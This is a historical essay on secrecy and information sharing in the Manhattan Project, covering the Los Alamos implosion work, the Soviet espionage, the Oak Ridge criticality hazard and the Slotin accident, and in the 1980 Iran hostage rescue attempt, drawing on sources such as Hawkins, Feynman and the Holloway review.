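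- **Spontaneous fission.** Physicists at Berkeley had measured it in uranium. At Los Alamos they refined the measurements and extended them to plutonium made in a cyclotron, a particle accelerator. The rate appeared low enough for a gun.
- **A report from France.** In the summer of 1943 the laboratory heard that the physicist Frédéric Joliot had found neutrons coming from polonium. The Governing Board doubted the report but recorded it and decided to look into spontaneous neutron emission in general. Work then began on more sensitive neutron counters.
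- **An unsuccessful bomb design.** Other measurements, made for a proposed bomb of uranium hydride, suggested that uranium-235 sometimes absorbed a neutron without splitting. Theorists expected plutonium-239 to do the same and become plutonium-240. The longer the plutonium stayed in a reactor, the more of this isotope it would contain.

In the summer of 1944 the laboratory tested plutonium from the reactor at Oak Ridge. This plutonium had received far more neutrons than the cyclotron samples, and it contained plutonium-240, which fissioned spontaneously at a high rate. Plutonium from the full-scale reactors at Hanford would release so many neutrons that no practical gun could bring the pieces together in time.

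This resembles the kind of error that shared data is supposed to catch. The people studying uranium hydride had no special reason to worry about the plutonium gun, and the earlier test of plutonium had looked reassuring. Teams at Los Alamos, unlike those elsewhere in the project, could discuss one another's results, and the physicists already knew what to look for when the new sample arrived.

But the case only modestly supports unified access. Hawkins and colleagues do not credit any colloquium with the discovery. The exchanges they describe took place between theorists and measurement groups, and among managers on the Governing Board. A project with strict compartments and a few well-informed scientific managers might have made the same connections. More discussion also could not have confirmed the problem much earlier, because the laboratory had to wait for a reactor to produce the plutonium.

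### The August 1944 reorganisation

Separating plutonium-240 from plutonium-239 would have required another huge plant, and there was no time to build one. The only real hope was implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a sphere of plutonium until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and does so much faster than a gun could. But in July 1944 the laboratory had no experimental result that gave good reason to think implosion would work.

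In August, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion. One new division, under Bacher, studied the physics of implosion, and another, under the chemist George Kistiakowsky, developed the explosives. The laboratory readily moved chemists and physicists from the plutonium gun to the implosion program. Their familiarity with the rest of the work may have helped them switch, but scientists were scarce, so managers had a strong reason to use them anyway.

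The new divisions depended so closely on one another that general openness was not enough to coordinate them. The laboratory assigned theorists to particular experimental groups to attend their meetings and advise them. Committees with members from several divisions planned experiments and the use of machine-shop time and scarce material. From March 1945 a "Cowpuncher" Committee directed the whole implosion effort and issued a detailed progress report twice a month. Meanwhile a Technical Board, which Oppenheimer had set up to replace part of the overloaded Governing Board, stopped meeting because smaller committees had taken over its work.

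This form of communication demands more than permission to attend a talk, because somebody had to decide which people needed to meet and then make sure that they did. It can also coexist with a good deal of compartmentalization, as long as the managers have access to enough of the work to choose the right people.

### Where implosion came from

The sources of the implosion design can be separated more clearly, because Hawkins and colleagues name the people behind several of the main steps.

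| Date | Contribution | Source | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1943 | Specific proposals for implosion | Seth Neddermeyer, a staff physicist | Planning conferences for staff and consultants |
| Autumn 1943 | Much larger explosive charges could make implosion far faster | John von Neumann, a mathematician | A consultant's visit |
| October 1943 | A decision to strengthen the work | Governing Board | A managers' meeting |
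| Spring 1944 | Calculations of how a symmetrical implosion would behave | Theoretical Division | Specialist groups using IBM machines |
| Spring 1944 | Shaped explosive "lenses" to make the blast converge evenly | James Tuck | A member of the British mission |
| May 1944 | A warning that light material pushing on heavy material is unstable | Geoffrey Taylor, a British physicist | A consultant's visit |

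The April conferences are the best example of a contribution from open discussion. Robert Serber, one of Oppenheimer's theorists, gave new arrivals lectures on what the project knew about bombs, and the staff then planned the research with invited experts. But these meetings took place before the weekly colloquium existed, and the table does not list the colloquium as the source of any step.

Implosion also shows that people can hear a good idea and do little with it. By the summer of 1943 staff had considered explosive lenses and the possible benefits of compressing the nuclear material. Yet implosion remained a sideline for one small group, while most of the weapon designers worked on gun-type designs. The laboratory gave it high priority only after von Neumann, who had experience with armour-piercing charges, explained its potential. The staff had lacked expertise, experimental methods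 and a reason to move people from work that seemed more likely to succeed, but compartments had not hidden the idea from them.

Taylor supplied another kind of missing expertise, in the movement of fluids and shock waves. Most of the physicists knew nuclear reactions well but had little experience in this area, so their work on implosion was too formal and mathematical. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who first came in December 1943, noticed that the staff had neglected the fission process itself under the pressure of everyday problems, and he prompted new experiments.

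These visitors are stronger evidence for using cross-cleared reviewers than for letting everyone see everything. They were few, had exceptional knowledge, and were not absorbed in the daily work. Free discussion probably made them more useful, since their hosts could explain a whole problem during a short visit. But the strict perimeter limited how many of them could come.

### Morale, charisma and the colloquium

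Hawkins and colleagues write that the colloquium served less to provide information than to maintain "the sense of common effort and responsibility". They concede that it was the hardest of the laboratory's channels to justify on narrow technical grounds. Their concession is persuasive because David Hawkins, who wrote the volume on the war years, had been one of Oppenheimer's administrators and had no obvious reason to understate the colloquium's results. Technical information passed mainly through group meetings, seminars, written reports and informal conversation.

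A colloquium could still have led to technical progress that nobody recorded, for example if someone heard a talk and later asked the speaker a useful question. Morale can matter too, especially when a laboratory has just had to abandon its main design and start again. But both effects are hard to measure, and the staff had other reasons to be committed, including the war and the excitement of the work.

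Oppenheimer's charisma is another complication. Drawing on what participants later said about him, Thorpe and Shapin argue in *Who was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (2000) that authority and communication at Los Alamos were contested and unclear, and that his charisma allowed him to speak for, and eventually embody, an open and collegial way of working. He had been an unlikely choice for director. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Closer look at father of atomic bomb* (2023), Shapin recalled a colleague saying that Oppenheimer couldn't run a hamburger stand.

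If Thorpe and Shapin are right, open discussion required both formal permission and the staff's belief that the director wanted them to talk and would defend them when Groves objected. Another laboratory could therefore copy the white badges and weekly meetings and get much less from them. The testimony has limits as evidence, since participants may remember the atmosphere of a famous success more fondly than that of a failure.

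### What the spies took

The outer perimeter failed to keep out Soviet spies. The National Counterintelligence Center judges that their work at Los Alamos in late 1944 and early 1945 produced the most useful information of any Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project. American counterintelligence agents did not discover this spying until after the war.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on Britain's bomb research, did the most damage. He was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union when he arrived in New York with a British team in December 1943. There he worked on the theory of gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, and gave his courier, Harry Gold, papers he had written on it. A few days before his arrest in February 1950, he told Michael Perrin, a British atomic official, that he had understood the scale of the American program and the importance of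 plutonium only after he moved to Los Alamos in August 1944.

His reports then became much broader. According to his confession, he gave Gold a summary in February 1945 that covered plutonium-240's high rate of spontaneous fission, the need for implosion and the approximate amount of plutonium in a bomb. In June he gave him a detailed description of the weapon. The National Counterintelligence Center dates his first transfer of such material to June, which conflicts with the confession.

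Fuchs's case is almost a natural experiment, because the same spy, with the same motives and courier, worked under two sets of rules. In New York, compartmentalization limited what he could give away. At Los Alamos he had more access, but his job had also changed. He joined the theoretical group that worked on implosion, so he would have needed to know a great deal about the most valuable part of the design even under strict need-to-know rules. Tighter rules might have kept him from learning the plutonium measurements, some dimensions and details of other parts of the bomb.

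Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at the laboratory, began passing information in the autumn of 1944, independently of Fuchs. His job included experiments on implosion, so he too learned important secrets through his own work. The Department of Energy describes his material as an important supplement to Fuchs's and a confirmation of it. A foreign government with two spies who can see the same things can check whether either is wrong or has been fed false information. Narrower access would have made such checks harder.

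David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, was a machinist in a shop that made parts for the implosion experiments. He was not a staff member, so he could not attend the colloquium. He passed on sketches of moulds for the explosive lenses and a crude description of the bomb, which were much less useful than Fuchs's reports. The limits on his access seem to have worked, though imperfectly, since he testified at the 1951 trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg that he had listened to conversations about other parts of the project and questioned the speakers.

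The more compartmentalized sites also had spies. At Berkeley, employees passed on information about the laboratory's work, and a scientist later told Soviet officials about the reactor process, some chemistry and the newly arrived British scientists. In Chicago, a Soviet agent had collected a lot of technical information by April 1944. Compartments therefore did not prevent leaks, though they probably reduced what each leak could reveal. But the bomb was designed at Los Alamos, so spies there would have had more valuable information to steal under almost any rules.

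George Koval is a harder case. He was born in Iowa and became an agent of Soviet military intelligence before the US Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge in 1944. His job monitoring radiation took him through many parts of the tightly compartmentalized site. In 1945 he moved to Dayton, Ohio, where the project processed polonium for the initiator, the small device that releases neutrons to start the bomb's chain reaction. Russian officials have credited him with providing information about the initiator, but it is difficult to establish how much he sent during the war.

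Koval probably learned less about the complete weapon than Fuchs did, as one would expect from the compartments, but he saw more than most workers because his job was to protect them. Someone who checks for danger throughout a project has to cross its internal barriers, and that access makes them an attractive recruit for a spy service.

### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. In 1951 the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet program at least eighteen months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies a saving of about two years. The Soviet test of an improved design of its own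 in September 1951 fits that estimate.

Only part of this saving can be due to free discussion at Los Alamos. The estimates include information from Britain and other American sites, and what Fuchs and Hall learned through their own jobs. Knowing the design also saved no time on tasks that Soviet engineers had to do themselves, such as finding enough uranium and building reactors. If internal compartments had cut the total saving by a quarter, for example, the Soviet bomb would have come about five or six months later.

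However, compartments might have slowed the response to the plutonium crisis in 1944, and even a short delay would have mattered greatly to Groves. The Soviet Union could not use what it stole to make a bomb until four years after the war. The bargain at Los Alamos therefore suited an urgent project whose most dangerous spies worked for a country still several years from having enough nuclear material.

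## The Oak Ridge uranium hazard that operators were not told about

The free discussion allowed within Los Alamos did not extend to other sites. While the uranium plants at Oak Ridge were starting up, visitors from Los Alamos found that staff planned to store and move enriched uranium in ways that could have started a nuclear reaction and killed people nearby. The fullest account is *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk the physicist Richard Feynman gave in 1975, about thirty years after the events.

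### How water changes the critical mass

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. If at least one of these splits another nucleus, a chain reaction continues. In a small piece of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface to keep the reaction going. A larger piece has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share escapes, and at the critical mass each fission causes, on average, exactly one more. Above that mass the reaction grows, often very fast.

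The critical mass depends on the purity and shape of the uranium and on whatever surrounds it or is mixed with it. A bare sphere of highly enriched metal needs about 50 kilograms, because the neutrons inside it are fast and usually pass uranium nuclei without splitting them. Slow neutrons are several hundred times more likely to split uranium-235. Water slows neutrons in fewer than twenty collisions, because a hydrogen nucleus weighs about the same as a neutron, which loses, on average, half its energy each time it hits one. Enriched uranium dissolved in water, with more water around it, can therefore become critical with about 0.8 kilograms of uranium-235 in roughly 15 litres of liquid.

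Los Alamos had direct evidence of this by May 1944, when its first small reactor, the Water Boiler, went critical with little more than half a kilogram of uranium-235. Hawkins and colleagues describe a steel sphere about a foot across, filled with a uranium solution and surrounded by bricks that reflected neutrons back into it. By contrast, the physicist Hugh Paxton (1980) writes in *Historical Perspective of Criticality Safety in the United States* that experimenters at Los Alamos in 1946 had nearly 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, in a compound mixed with a fluorine-based plastic, and it was not enough to go critical without added hydrogen.

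A chain reaction in a tank of uranium solution releases a burst of radiation that can kill anyone standing nearby. It would not have destroyed Oak Ridge as a bomb would, because the liquid heats up, bubbles and expands, which usually stops or slows the reaction.

### What Segrè saw

By Feynman's account, the discovery began when staff at Oak Ridge, which was producing tiny amounts of uranium-235, could not correctly measure how much a sample contained. Los Alamos sent instructions, but they did not help. Emilio Segrè, who led the Los Alamos group that studied radioactivity, said he would have to go and watch. The Army at first refused because its policy was to keep all information about Los Alamos in one place, but then relented.

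At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large bottle of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked if they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified. They said they would, and he asked if it would explode. The bottle he saw was probably harmless, since ordinary uranium in ordinary water cannot sustain a chain reaction in any quantity. The danger would come when the plant handled enriched uranium the same way.

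Feynman said that the senior people at the plant knew they were separating uranium, but not how the bomb worked or how powerful it would be. The people below them did not know what the work was for. William Wilcox, a chemist who arrived in October 1943 and worked at the Y-12 enrichment plant, gave a similar account in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)*. He and his colleagues could refer to uranium only by a code name, under threat of imprisonment.

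The Army kept the staff ignorant because it wanted to hide the purpose of the work and believed there was no danger to explain. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required, which Feynman put at 20 kilograms "or whatever it was", and that the plant would never hold that much purified material. If no smaller amount had been dangerous, withholding the subject of critical masses would have been a sensible use of the need-to-know rule. But the officers did not know that water slows neutrons and so makes much smaller amounts dangerous. They would have thought a bottle containing 0.8 kilograms held only 4 percent of a dangerous amount.

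Segrè's question alarmed the people at the plant. According to Feynman, the Army took their alarm as proof that it should not have let any information reach them.

### Oppenheimer's terms

Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the entire plant and note where uranium would be concentrated. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be brought together. Robert Christy's group worked on uranium in solution, and Feynman's worked on dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge, but he caught pneumonia, so Feynman went.

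Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large number of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so two stacks that are safe separately can be dangerous together. The plant could fix the problem fairly easily by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and spacing the boxes according to simple rules.

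Before the visit, Oppenheimer named several technically able people at Oak Ridge and told Feynman to make sure that they attended the meeting and understood how to make the plant safe. If they were missing, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety.

They did attend, but a colonel sent word that Feynman should tell them only what to do, not how neutrons work. Feynman answered that people could not obey rules unless they understood the reasons. He then used Oppenheimer's threat, saying that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility unless the staff were "fully informed as to how it works". The colonel asked for five minutes, thought about it at the window, and agreed. The threat probably helped because refusing would have left the colonel answerable for any accident.

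Oak Ridge then set up small groups to make their own calculations, and its engineers began redesigning the plant. When Feynman returned a few months later, they showed him blueprints for a plant designed so that no single stuck valve would cause a dangerous build-up. He could not read the symbols, so to find out whether one of them was a valve, he pointed to it and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and told him he had found a flaw. Feynman called this sensational luck, but the engineers, who now knew what a build-up could do, had worked out the consequences themselves.

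Feynman gave another example of the value of explaining the work. Young soldiers at Los Alamos were running calculations on IBM punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to tell them. They had done three problems in nine months, and afterwards they did nine in three months. The explanation wasn't the only reason, because Feynman had also replaced a manager who was neglecting the work, and the group learned to run several problems at once. But the soldiers also invented a way to correct a mistake by recalculating only the few cards it had affected, which is better evidence that understanding the work helped.

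Later safety specialists shared Feynman's distrust of unexplained rules. In a 1972 text that Schlesser (1992) reprinted in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, a training manual, Paxton warned that detailed rules set from a distance make people less alert, because they assume somebody else is taking care of them. He added that inflexible rules can produce awkward procedures, which tempt people to improvise. Paxton was an experienced specialist, but he offered no measurements to support these opinions.

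### How much of the story other evidence supports

Feynman told entertaining stories in which he came off well, so his account needs checking. He did not name the plant, but the building number he remembered, 90-207, fits the numbering used at Y-12.

| What Feynman recalled | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| The Army kept Los Alamos staff away from Oak Ridge | Hawkins and colleagues describe this policy |
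| Oak Ridge had trouble measuring its uranium-235 | Hawkins and colleagues say Los Alamos needed to know the plants' methods of analysis, but do not mention the trouble |
| Most plant workers did not know the purpose of their work | A National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview gives a similar picture of the secrecy |
| The idea of an explosion came as a complete surprise | A letter from a plant superintendent casts doubt on this |
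| Oppenheimer's terms and the colonel's five minutes | Feynman's memory alone |
| The stuck valve | Feynman's memory alone |

The letter came from a superintendent at Tennessee Eastman, the company that ran Y-12. He told Los Alamos that one area of the plant had no means of stopping a reaction if an unsafe quantity of uranium came together by accident, and asked about equipment for putting out such a reaction. So at least one manager knew these reactions were possible, though he seems to have thought of them as like fires. Feynman replied that cadmium or boron might help, but that a reaction could run away too quickly for chemicals to stop it.

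Paxton's history mentions neither Segrè nor Feynman. It traces the discipline of criticality safety, the prevention of accidental chain reactions, to the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge and the plutonium processing plant at Hanford. It also explains the early ignorance differently, saying that engineers had to design the plants without reliable data because the necessary experiments could not begin until there was enough enriched uranium or plutonium.

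Secrecy was only part of the problem, because even the theorists at Los Alamos had trouble calculating critical sizes. Hawkins and colleagues report that when Feynman's group predicted the critical size of uranium hydride, a compound that contains hydrogen, the first measurements differed from the prediction by about 50 percent. Fuller sharing would therefore have given Oak Ridge only rough limits with wide safety margins, but those would have been enough to correct a belief that was wrong by a factor of about 25.

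Feynman's claim that the plant "would have blown up" cannot be tested. Y-12 went on to enrich the tens of kilograms of uranium in the Hiroshima bomb, so a kilogram or more could plausibly have collected in one place. The plant did have an accident in June 1958, when a uranium-235 solution washed into a drum. According to Paxton's table, eight people received doses of 23 to 365 rads. The largest dose can be fatal, but none of them died. The fissions released about as much energy as burning a litre of petrol. By then the physics was no longer secret, and the industry had safety specialists.

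### How little information had to cross

In Feynman's account, the operators had hardly any limit to obey. The Army's officers had one in mind, the amount needed for a bomb, but did not realise that it held only for uranium without water. The colonel's solution was to give the staff rules without reasons. Such rules might have dealt with every hazard Feynman listed, but they would not have helped the staff recognise one he had missed, such as a new stack of boxes behind a wall. A solution that is safe in a narrow pipe can also become critical when someone drains it into a wide drum, because fewer neutrons escape.

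The physicists at Los Alamos understood all this but did not know how the plant stored its uranium, so they could not warn the staff. Segrè found the problem only because he had come to help with measurements. A written exchange about those measurements would probably never have mentioned how workers moved the bottles.

Los Alamos and Oak Ridge needed to exchange very little information. Los Alamos needed to know the positions, sizes and contents of the containers. Oak Ridge needed to know that too much uranium in one place starts a reaction, that water greatly reduces the amount required, that cadmium absorbs neutrons, and that keeping containers apart reduces the danger. None of this would have told anyone how to build the bomb. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome, which included Segrè, had published its discovery that slow neutrons are more effective in 1934. But the Army did have reason to protect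 the connection between that physics and the product of a particular factory.

The knowledge was available at Oak Ridge as well as in New Mexico. Clinton Laboratories, elsewhere on the site, had a reactor that used graphite to slow neutrons. Snell and Weinberg (1964), in *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor*, recall that the physicist Louis Slotin and his colleagues started its chain reaction in the early hours of 4 November 1943. It began sooner than planned because they had overestimated the critical mass. Any of them could have told the staff at Y-12 about slow neutrons if the rules had allowed it and someone had thought to ask.

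Repairing the plant therefore took only two visitors who could look around freely and permission to explain a few facts to the engineers and managers. It did not require unified access. Finding the hazard required letting an expert see parts of the plant unrelated to the reason for the visit, which is harder to write into a rule.

### Daghlian and Slotin

At Los Alamos, the people most at risk from a chain reaction knew what could happen. The critical assembly group put pieces of uranium or plutonium together by hand until they were close to a critical mass, and measured the neutrons. According to *Criticality and Radiation Accidents*, two of its members, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, had been on the team that assembled the plutonium core for the first bomb test in July 1945.

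On the night of 21 August 1945, Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core, with only a guard in the room. The bricks reflected escaping neutrons back into the plutonium, so each one brought the core closer to critical. His counters showed that one more brick would make the core supercritical, but as he pulled that brick away, he dropped it onto the stack. He died of radiation poisoning less than a month later.

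On 21 May 1946, Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver blade to hold up one side of a beryllium shell. The screwdriver slipped, and the shell closed around the plutonium. According to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, he scattered the pieces with his hands and stopped the reaction. He died nine days later. An Atomic Energy Commission table, *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*, lists the cause of both accidents as "hand stacking reflector".

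More information would not have saved either man. By 1945 the laboratory recorded every transfer of nuclear material between groups to prevent dangerous amounts from building up by accident, but this group assembled such amounts deliberately. Hawkins and colleagues write that the Health Group's only responsibility for these experiments was to make sure the men knew the dangers. They add that the work seemed so safe when done properly that people became overconfident.

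Robert Wilson, who led a different division, had also noticed the danger and reported it. He had earlier watched a stack of cubes grow while the neutron counter was off. According to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014), the counter lit up as soon as someone switched it on, and Wilson estimated that a few more cubes could have made the stack lethal. He protested angrily to Oppenheimer, but he had to leave for the bomb test site the next day and let the matter drop. He later believed he might have saved two lives by pursuing it. Open access had allowed someone from another division to see the hazard and take it straight to the director, but neither man followed it up.

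After Slotin's death, Los Alamos moved these experiments to remote control. Schlesser's manual attributes the earlier hands-on work to wartime urgency. That may explain why the practice began, but Slotin's accident happened nine months after the fighting ended.

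## The 1980 Iran hostage rescue and its missing outside reviewers

Segrè and Feynman found the hazards at Oak Ridge because the Army let two outsiders look around. In 1979, the planners of a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran considered letting a few outside experts examine their work. They decided against it to protect the secret, which they kept, but the mission still failed.

### The raid

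Iranians seized the US Embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, set up a task force under Major General James Vaught to plan a rescue in case negotiations failed. *Disaster at Desert One* (Valliere 1992) describes the plan, called Eagle Claw. Eight Navy helicopters would fly from the aircraft carrier Nimitz to Desert One, a dry lake bed in the Iranian desert. There they would meet six C-130 transport planes carrying fuel and the rescue force. The helicopters would take the soldiers to a hiding place closer to Tehran. The next night the soldiers would drive into the city and storm the embassy, and the helicopters would fly the hostages to an abandoned airfield where larger planes would be waiting.

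President Carter later told Congress that the plan required at least six working helicopters to go on from Desert One. Eight took off on the evening of 24 April 1980 for a low flight of nearly 600 nautical miles in the dark, but three dropped out, leaving five.

| Helicopter | What went wrong | What the crew did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A warning of a possible crack in a rotor blade; the crew landed and abandoned it | Inspectors had never found a crack in this model's blades |
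| 5 | Flight instruments failed in thick dust; it returned to the carrier | Clear air was 25 minutes ahead |
| 2 | A hydraulic pump failed; it reached Desert One but could not continue | Nothing that would have helped |

With five usable helicopters, Vaught decided to abort, and Carter agreed. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit one of the C-130s, starting a fire that killed eight servicemen and injured five. The survivors left in the remaining planes and abandoned five helicopters, three of which still held classified material.

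### Holloway's review group

In May 1980 the Joint Chiefs asked six senior officers to examine the failed mission. Admiral James Holloway, a retired head of the Navy, chaired the group of three retired and three serving officers from all four services. None had known about the mission beforehand. They had clearance for everything and could interview anyone in the Defense Department, which was more access than any outsider had been given to examine the plan.

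The group read the records, interviewed the main participants and watched night exercises. Each member then listed everything about the mission that troubled him. The group combined the lists into 23 issues, 11 of which it considered major. For each issue it set out the facts, the planners' reasons, an alternative and that alternative's likely drawbacks. It delivered its findings on 23 July, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. An unclassified version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Iran Hostage Rescue Mission Report* (1980), became public in August.

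The members all agreed that no single action had caused the failure and that none of their alternatives could have guaranteed success. They found no "culpable neglect or incompetence". But they reported to the same Joint Chiefs who had approved the plan. William Odom, an officer on the National Security Council staff, read the full classified text and believed the members had softened their judgements to avoid assigning blame publicly. In *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff*, he wrote that the evidence could justify forced resignations at a very high level.

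### Planners who checked their own plan

Early on, the task force considered asking a few people with special operations experience to review the plan as it developed, but decided against it to limit the number of people who knew about the mission. The planners therefore reviewed their own work. Vaught recognised this weakness and tested as many parts of the plan as he could in exercises.

The Joint Chiefs should have provided the next check. They heard three briefings, but the same secrecy rule shut out their staffs, who normally examine a proposal first. As far as Holloway's group could tell, nobody issued the final plan in writing, so the Chiefs could not study it in their offices either. Odom sat in on one briefing and wondered how they could know "what they pretended to know about feasibilities".

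An outsider might have suggested using C-130s to guide the helicopters. The helicopter crews had no navigators and little confidence in their new navigation equipment, so they relied mainly on night-vision goggles and estimates of speed and direction. The better-equipped C-130s crossed the Iranian coast at about the same time and place and could have slowed down to lead them. The planners did not consider this because they expected clear weather and thought the difference in speed would complicate the flight. Yet C-130s had guided helicopters in the 1970 raid on the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam. The planners could have consulted someone like Leroy Manor, who had commanded that raid and since retired. He later served on Holloway's group, which concluded that C-130 guides would most likely have brought Helicopter 5 to Desert One and allowed the mission to continue.

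The planners had access to the facts about the C-130s, but nobody had the job of asking what would happen if the weather was bad. The omission is therefore a good argument for outside review, but it provides little evidence about whether people inside the task force should have seen more. A reviewer might also have trusted the forecast, as the planners did.

A reviewer might also have questioned the number of helicopters. An analysis of 18 months of fleet data seemed to support sending eight. Holloway's group thought an unconstrained planner would have wanted 10 to 12, and found that the Nimitz had room for a few more than eight. Concern for secrecy had apparently pushed the planners towards the smallest workable force. If each helicopter independently had a 25% chance of dropping out (an invented figure), at least six would remain 68% of the time with eight sent, and 92% of the time with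 ten. The advantage of sending ten would be smaller if one cause, such as dust, stopped several helicopters at once.

### The missing rehearsal

The units trained at widely separated places. Parts of the force practised together in the western US desert, but the whole force never rehearsed the final plan. Each unit received only the parts of the plan considered essential to its own role, although the group thought every unit's leader should have known the whole plan by the final stages. The C-130 and helicopter crews did not always meet after a joint exercise to discuss it. Some C-130 crews flew straight home and sent in their comments instead.

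Secrecy was a major reason for this, but there were others. The plan kept changing with new intelligence, and from mid-December the force had to be able to leave at short notice. The planners also believed the crews had practised desert operations enough. Their last test of the Desert One refuelling, on 13 and 14 April, used only two C-130s and four helicopters.

At the real site, engine noise made it hard to hear voices or radios, and people were barely recognisable in the dark. The commander there had no marked command post, and key personnel wore nothing to identify them. Some helicopter pilots later said they had not known who was giving them orders. They had to ask who was telling them to leave their aircraft and board the C-130s.

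A full rehearsal could well have exposed these problems. But Valliere notes that neither Colonel James Kyle, the commander at Desert One, nor Colonel Charlie Beckwith, who led the rescue force, mentioned confusion over who was in charge, though they may have been the people least likely to notice it. Holloway's group thought clearer command at Desert One would have made the operation run more smoothly but not changed its outcome. It did not claim that a rehearsal would have prevented the collision.

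### What the forecasters knew about dust

The task force had its own team of Air Force weather forecasters. From December 1979 it also had information from a 1970 intelligence survey on how often dust hung in the air over Iran, and the plan's weather annex eventually included a table of dust frequency by place and month. The crews had trained in American deserts. Valliere explains that dust there settles when the wind drops, but fine Iranian dust can linger for hours, often a hundred miles from the storm that raised it.

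The helicopter pilots said nobody had told them about the suspended dust they flew into. To protect secrecy, the forecasters, who worked in the task force's intelligence section, had little or no direct contact with the crews who would fly the mission. An intelligence officer carried weather information to the training sites instead. Experienced pilots on the planning staff, however, could talk to the forecasters.

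An intermediary can deliver a forecast but may not know which details matter to a pilot. In a conversation, a pilot could have asked what else might block the view, and a forecaster could have learned how much the crews depended on seeing the ground. Holloway's group thought the questions that needed answers most often came up in this kind of exchange. Accounts differ on whether the C-130 pilots were also unaware of the dust. The group found that they were, but Valliere writes that they knew about it. The group's version is probably safer because its members interviewed participants within months of the raid.

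The forecast for 24 April did not include the dust. The helicopters flew through it for about two hours, lost sight of one another and reached Desert One 50 to 85 minutes late. The group doubted that earlier conversations would have saved the mission that night, but better-informed pilots might have turned back and kept another attempt possible. A C-130 sent ahead would have found the dust first, but the planners feared that one more aircraft over the route would attract attention. The Christian Science Monitor quoted Holloway as saying the planners should also have considered flying the mission on instruments.

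### One message and one false alarm

Because of radio silence, the crew of Helicopter 5 also didn't learn what the leading C-130 crew knew about the dust cloud and the clear weather at Desert One. The helicopter's pilot turned back about 55 minutes from the site, and later said he would probably have continued if he had known. His helicopter would have been the sixth to arrive, and the group believed the mission would then have gone ahead. It also found that there were secure ways to send the information with little risk of discovery. Even with six helicopters, however, the late arrival could have endangered the next stage.

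Of the failures caused by secrecy, this one most clearly affected the outcome. A short message between crews already on the mission would have been enough to correct it. Even if everyone had seen the whole plan beforehand, the pilot would not have known what the weather was like that night.

Passing on information freely could also do harm. Helicopter crews received an unchecked report about Iranian radar that contradicted the analysts' conclusions, and it may have affected how low some of them flew. The group proposed sending raw reports through intelligence staff for checking. But this can also keep accurate information from crews. The pilots' weather forecasts had already gone through an intelligence officer, and the warning about dust had not reached them.

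In *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence Turner*, CIA director Stansfield Turner objected to the radar finding and to the suggestion that intelligence agencies had been slow to help. He understood the group to be blaming a casual conversation between a pilot and a CIA officer aboard the Nimitz, and asked why this mattered if, as the group said, radar had not caused the abort. Turner was defending his own agency and had seen only two of the 23 issues.

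### The case for the planners

The rescuers had to reach the embassy before the captors could kill or move the hostages, so the plan depended on complete surprise. The planners also had reason to distrust Washington. Valliere reports that Lieutenant General John Pustay, assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled incessant leaks from the White House and frequent ones from the Pentagon. Unusual activity in regular military units might also have alerted Soviet observers.

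The plan stayed secret through more than five months of preparation, and compartments were only part of the reason. Some people on the edge of the task force guessed what it was planning, and intelligence officers who handled its requests worked out the essentials, but they kept quiet. Some of those officers felt they would have been more effective at the start if someone had told them the purpose.

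Holloway's group said that judging whether there had been too much secrecy was perhaps its most difficult task. It admitted that nobody could predict how far the rules could have been relaxed before the secret escaped. It still concluded that most, if not all, of its alternatives would have been safe under a more precise security plan, based on "selective disclosure rather than minimum disclosure". This was the opinion of experienced officers who already knew that the secret had been kept and that the helicopters had failed. Odom thought the group was too hard on some of the security measures, but agreed that secrecy had made most of the other ten major issues worse.

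The alternatives also carried different risks. The planners' case was weakest against letting forecasters and pilots talk, since both groups were already working on the mission and would have needed little more than extra trips to the training site. A review panel would have added a few carefully chosen people to a secret that the planners, the aircrews and a ground force of at least 80 already shared in part. The planners' case was strongest against a full rehearsal, the riskiest option, because it would have gathered many aircraft and soldiers in one place, where an observer might have worked out their purpose.

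### Equipment, command and chance

The group named poor visibility and an unexpectedly high rate of helicopter failures as the direct causes of the abort. The hydraulic failure in Helicopter 2 was the clearest example of equipment trouble. A spare pump would not have helped, because the crew could not have finished the repair and the next flight before daylight.

The loss of Helicopter 6 was partly a failure of information, though no secrecy rule caused it. The warning meant that a blade might have lost its internal gas pressure, which could result from a crack or a leaking valve. Inspectors had found no cracks in this model's blades in more than 38,000 flying hours. Since 1974 the US Air Force had allowed related helicopters to fly at moderate speeds for up to five hours after such a warning. Desert One was about three hours away, so the helicopter could have reached it within that limit,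 though perhaps not completed the mission. The crew followed its normal procedure and abandoned the helicopter. The same warning had appeared in training, and the group thought the staff of an established squadron might have investigated it.

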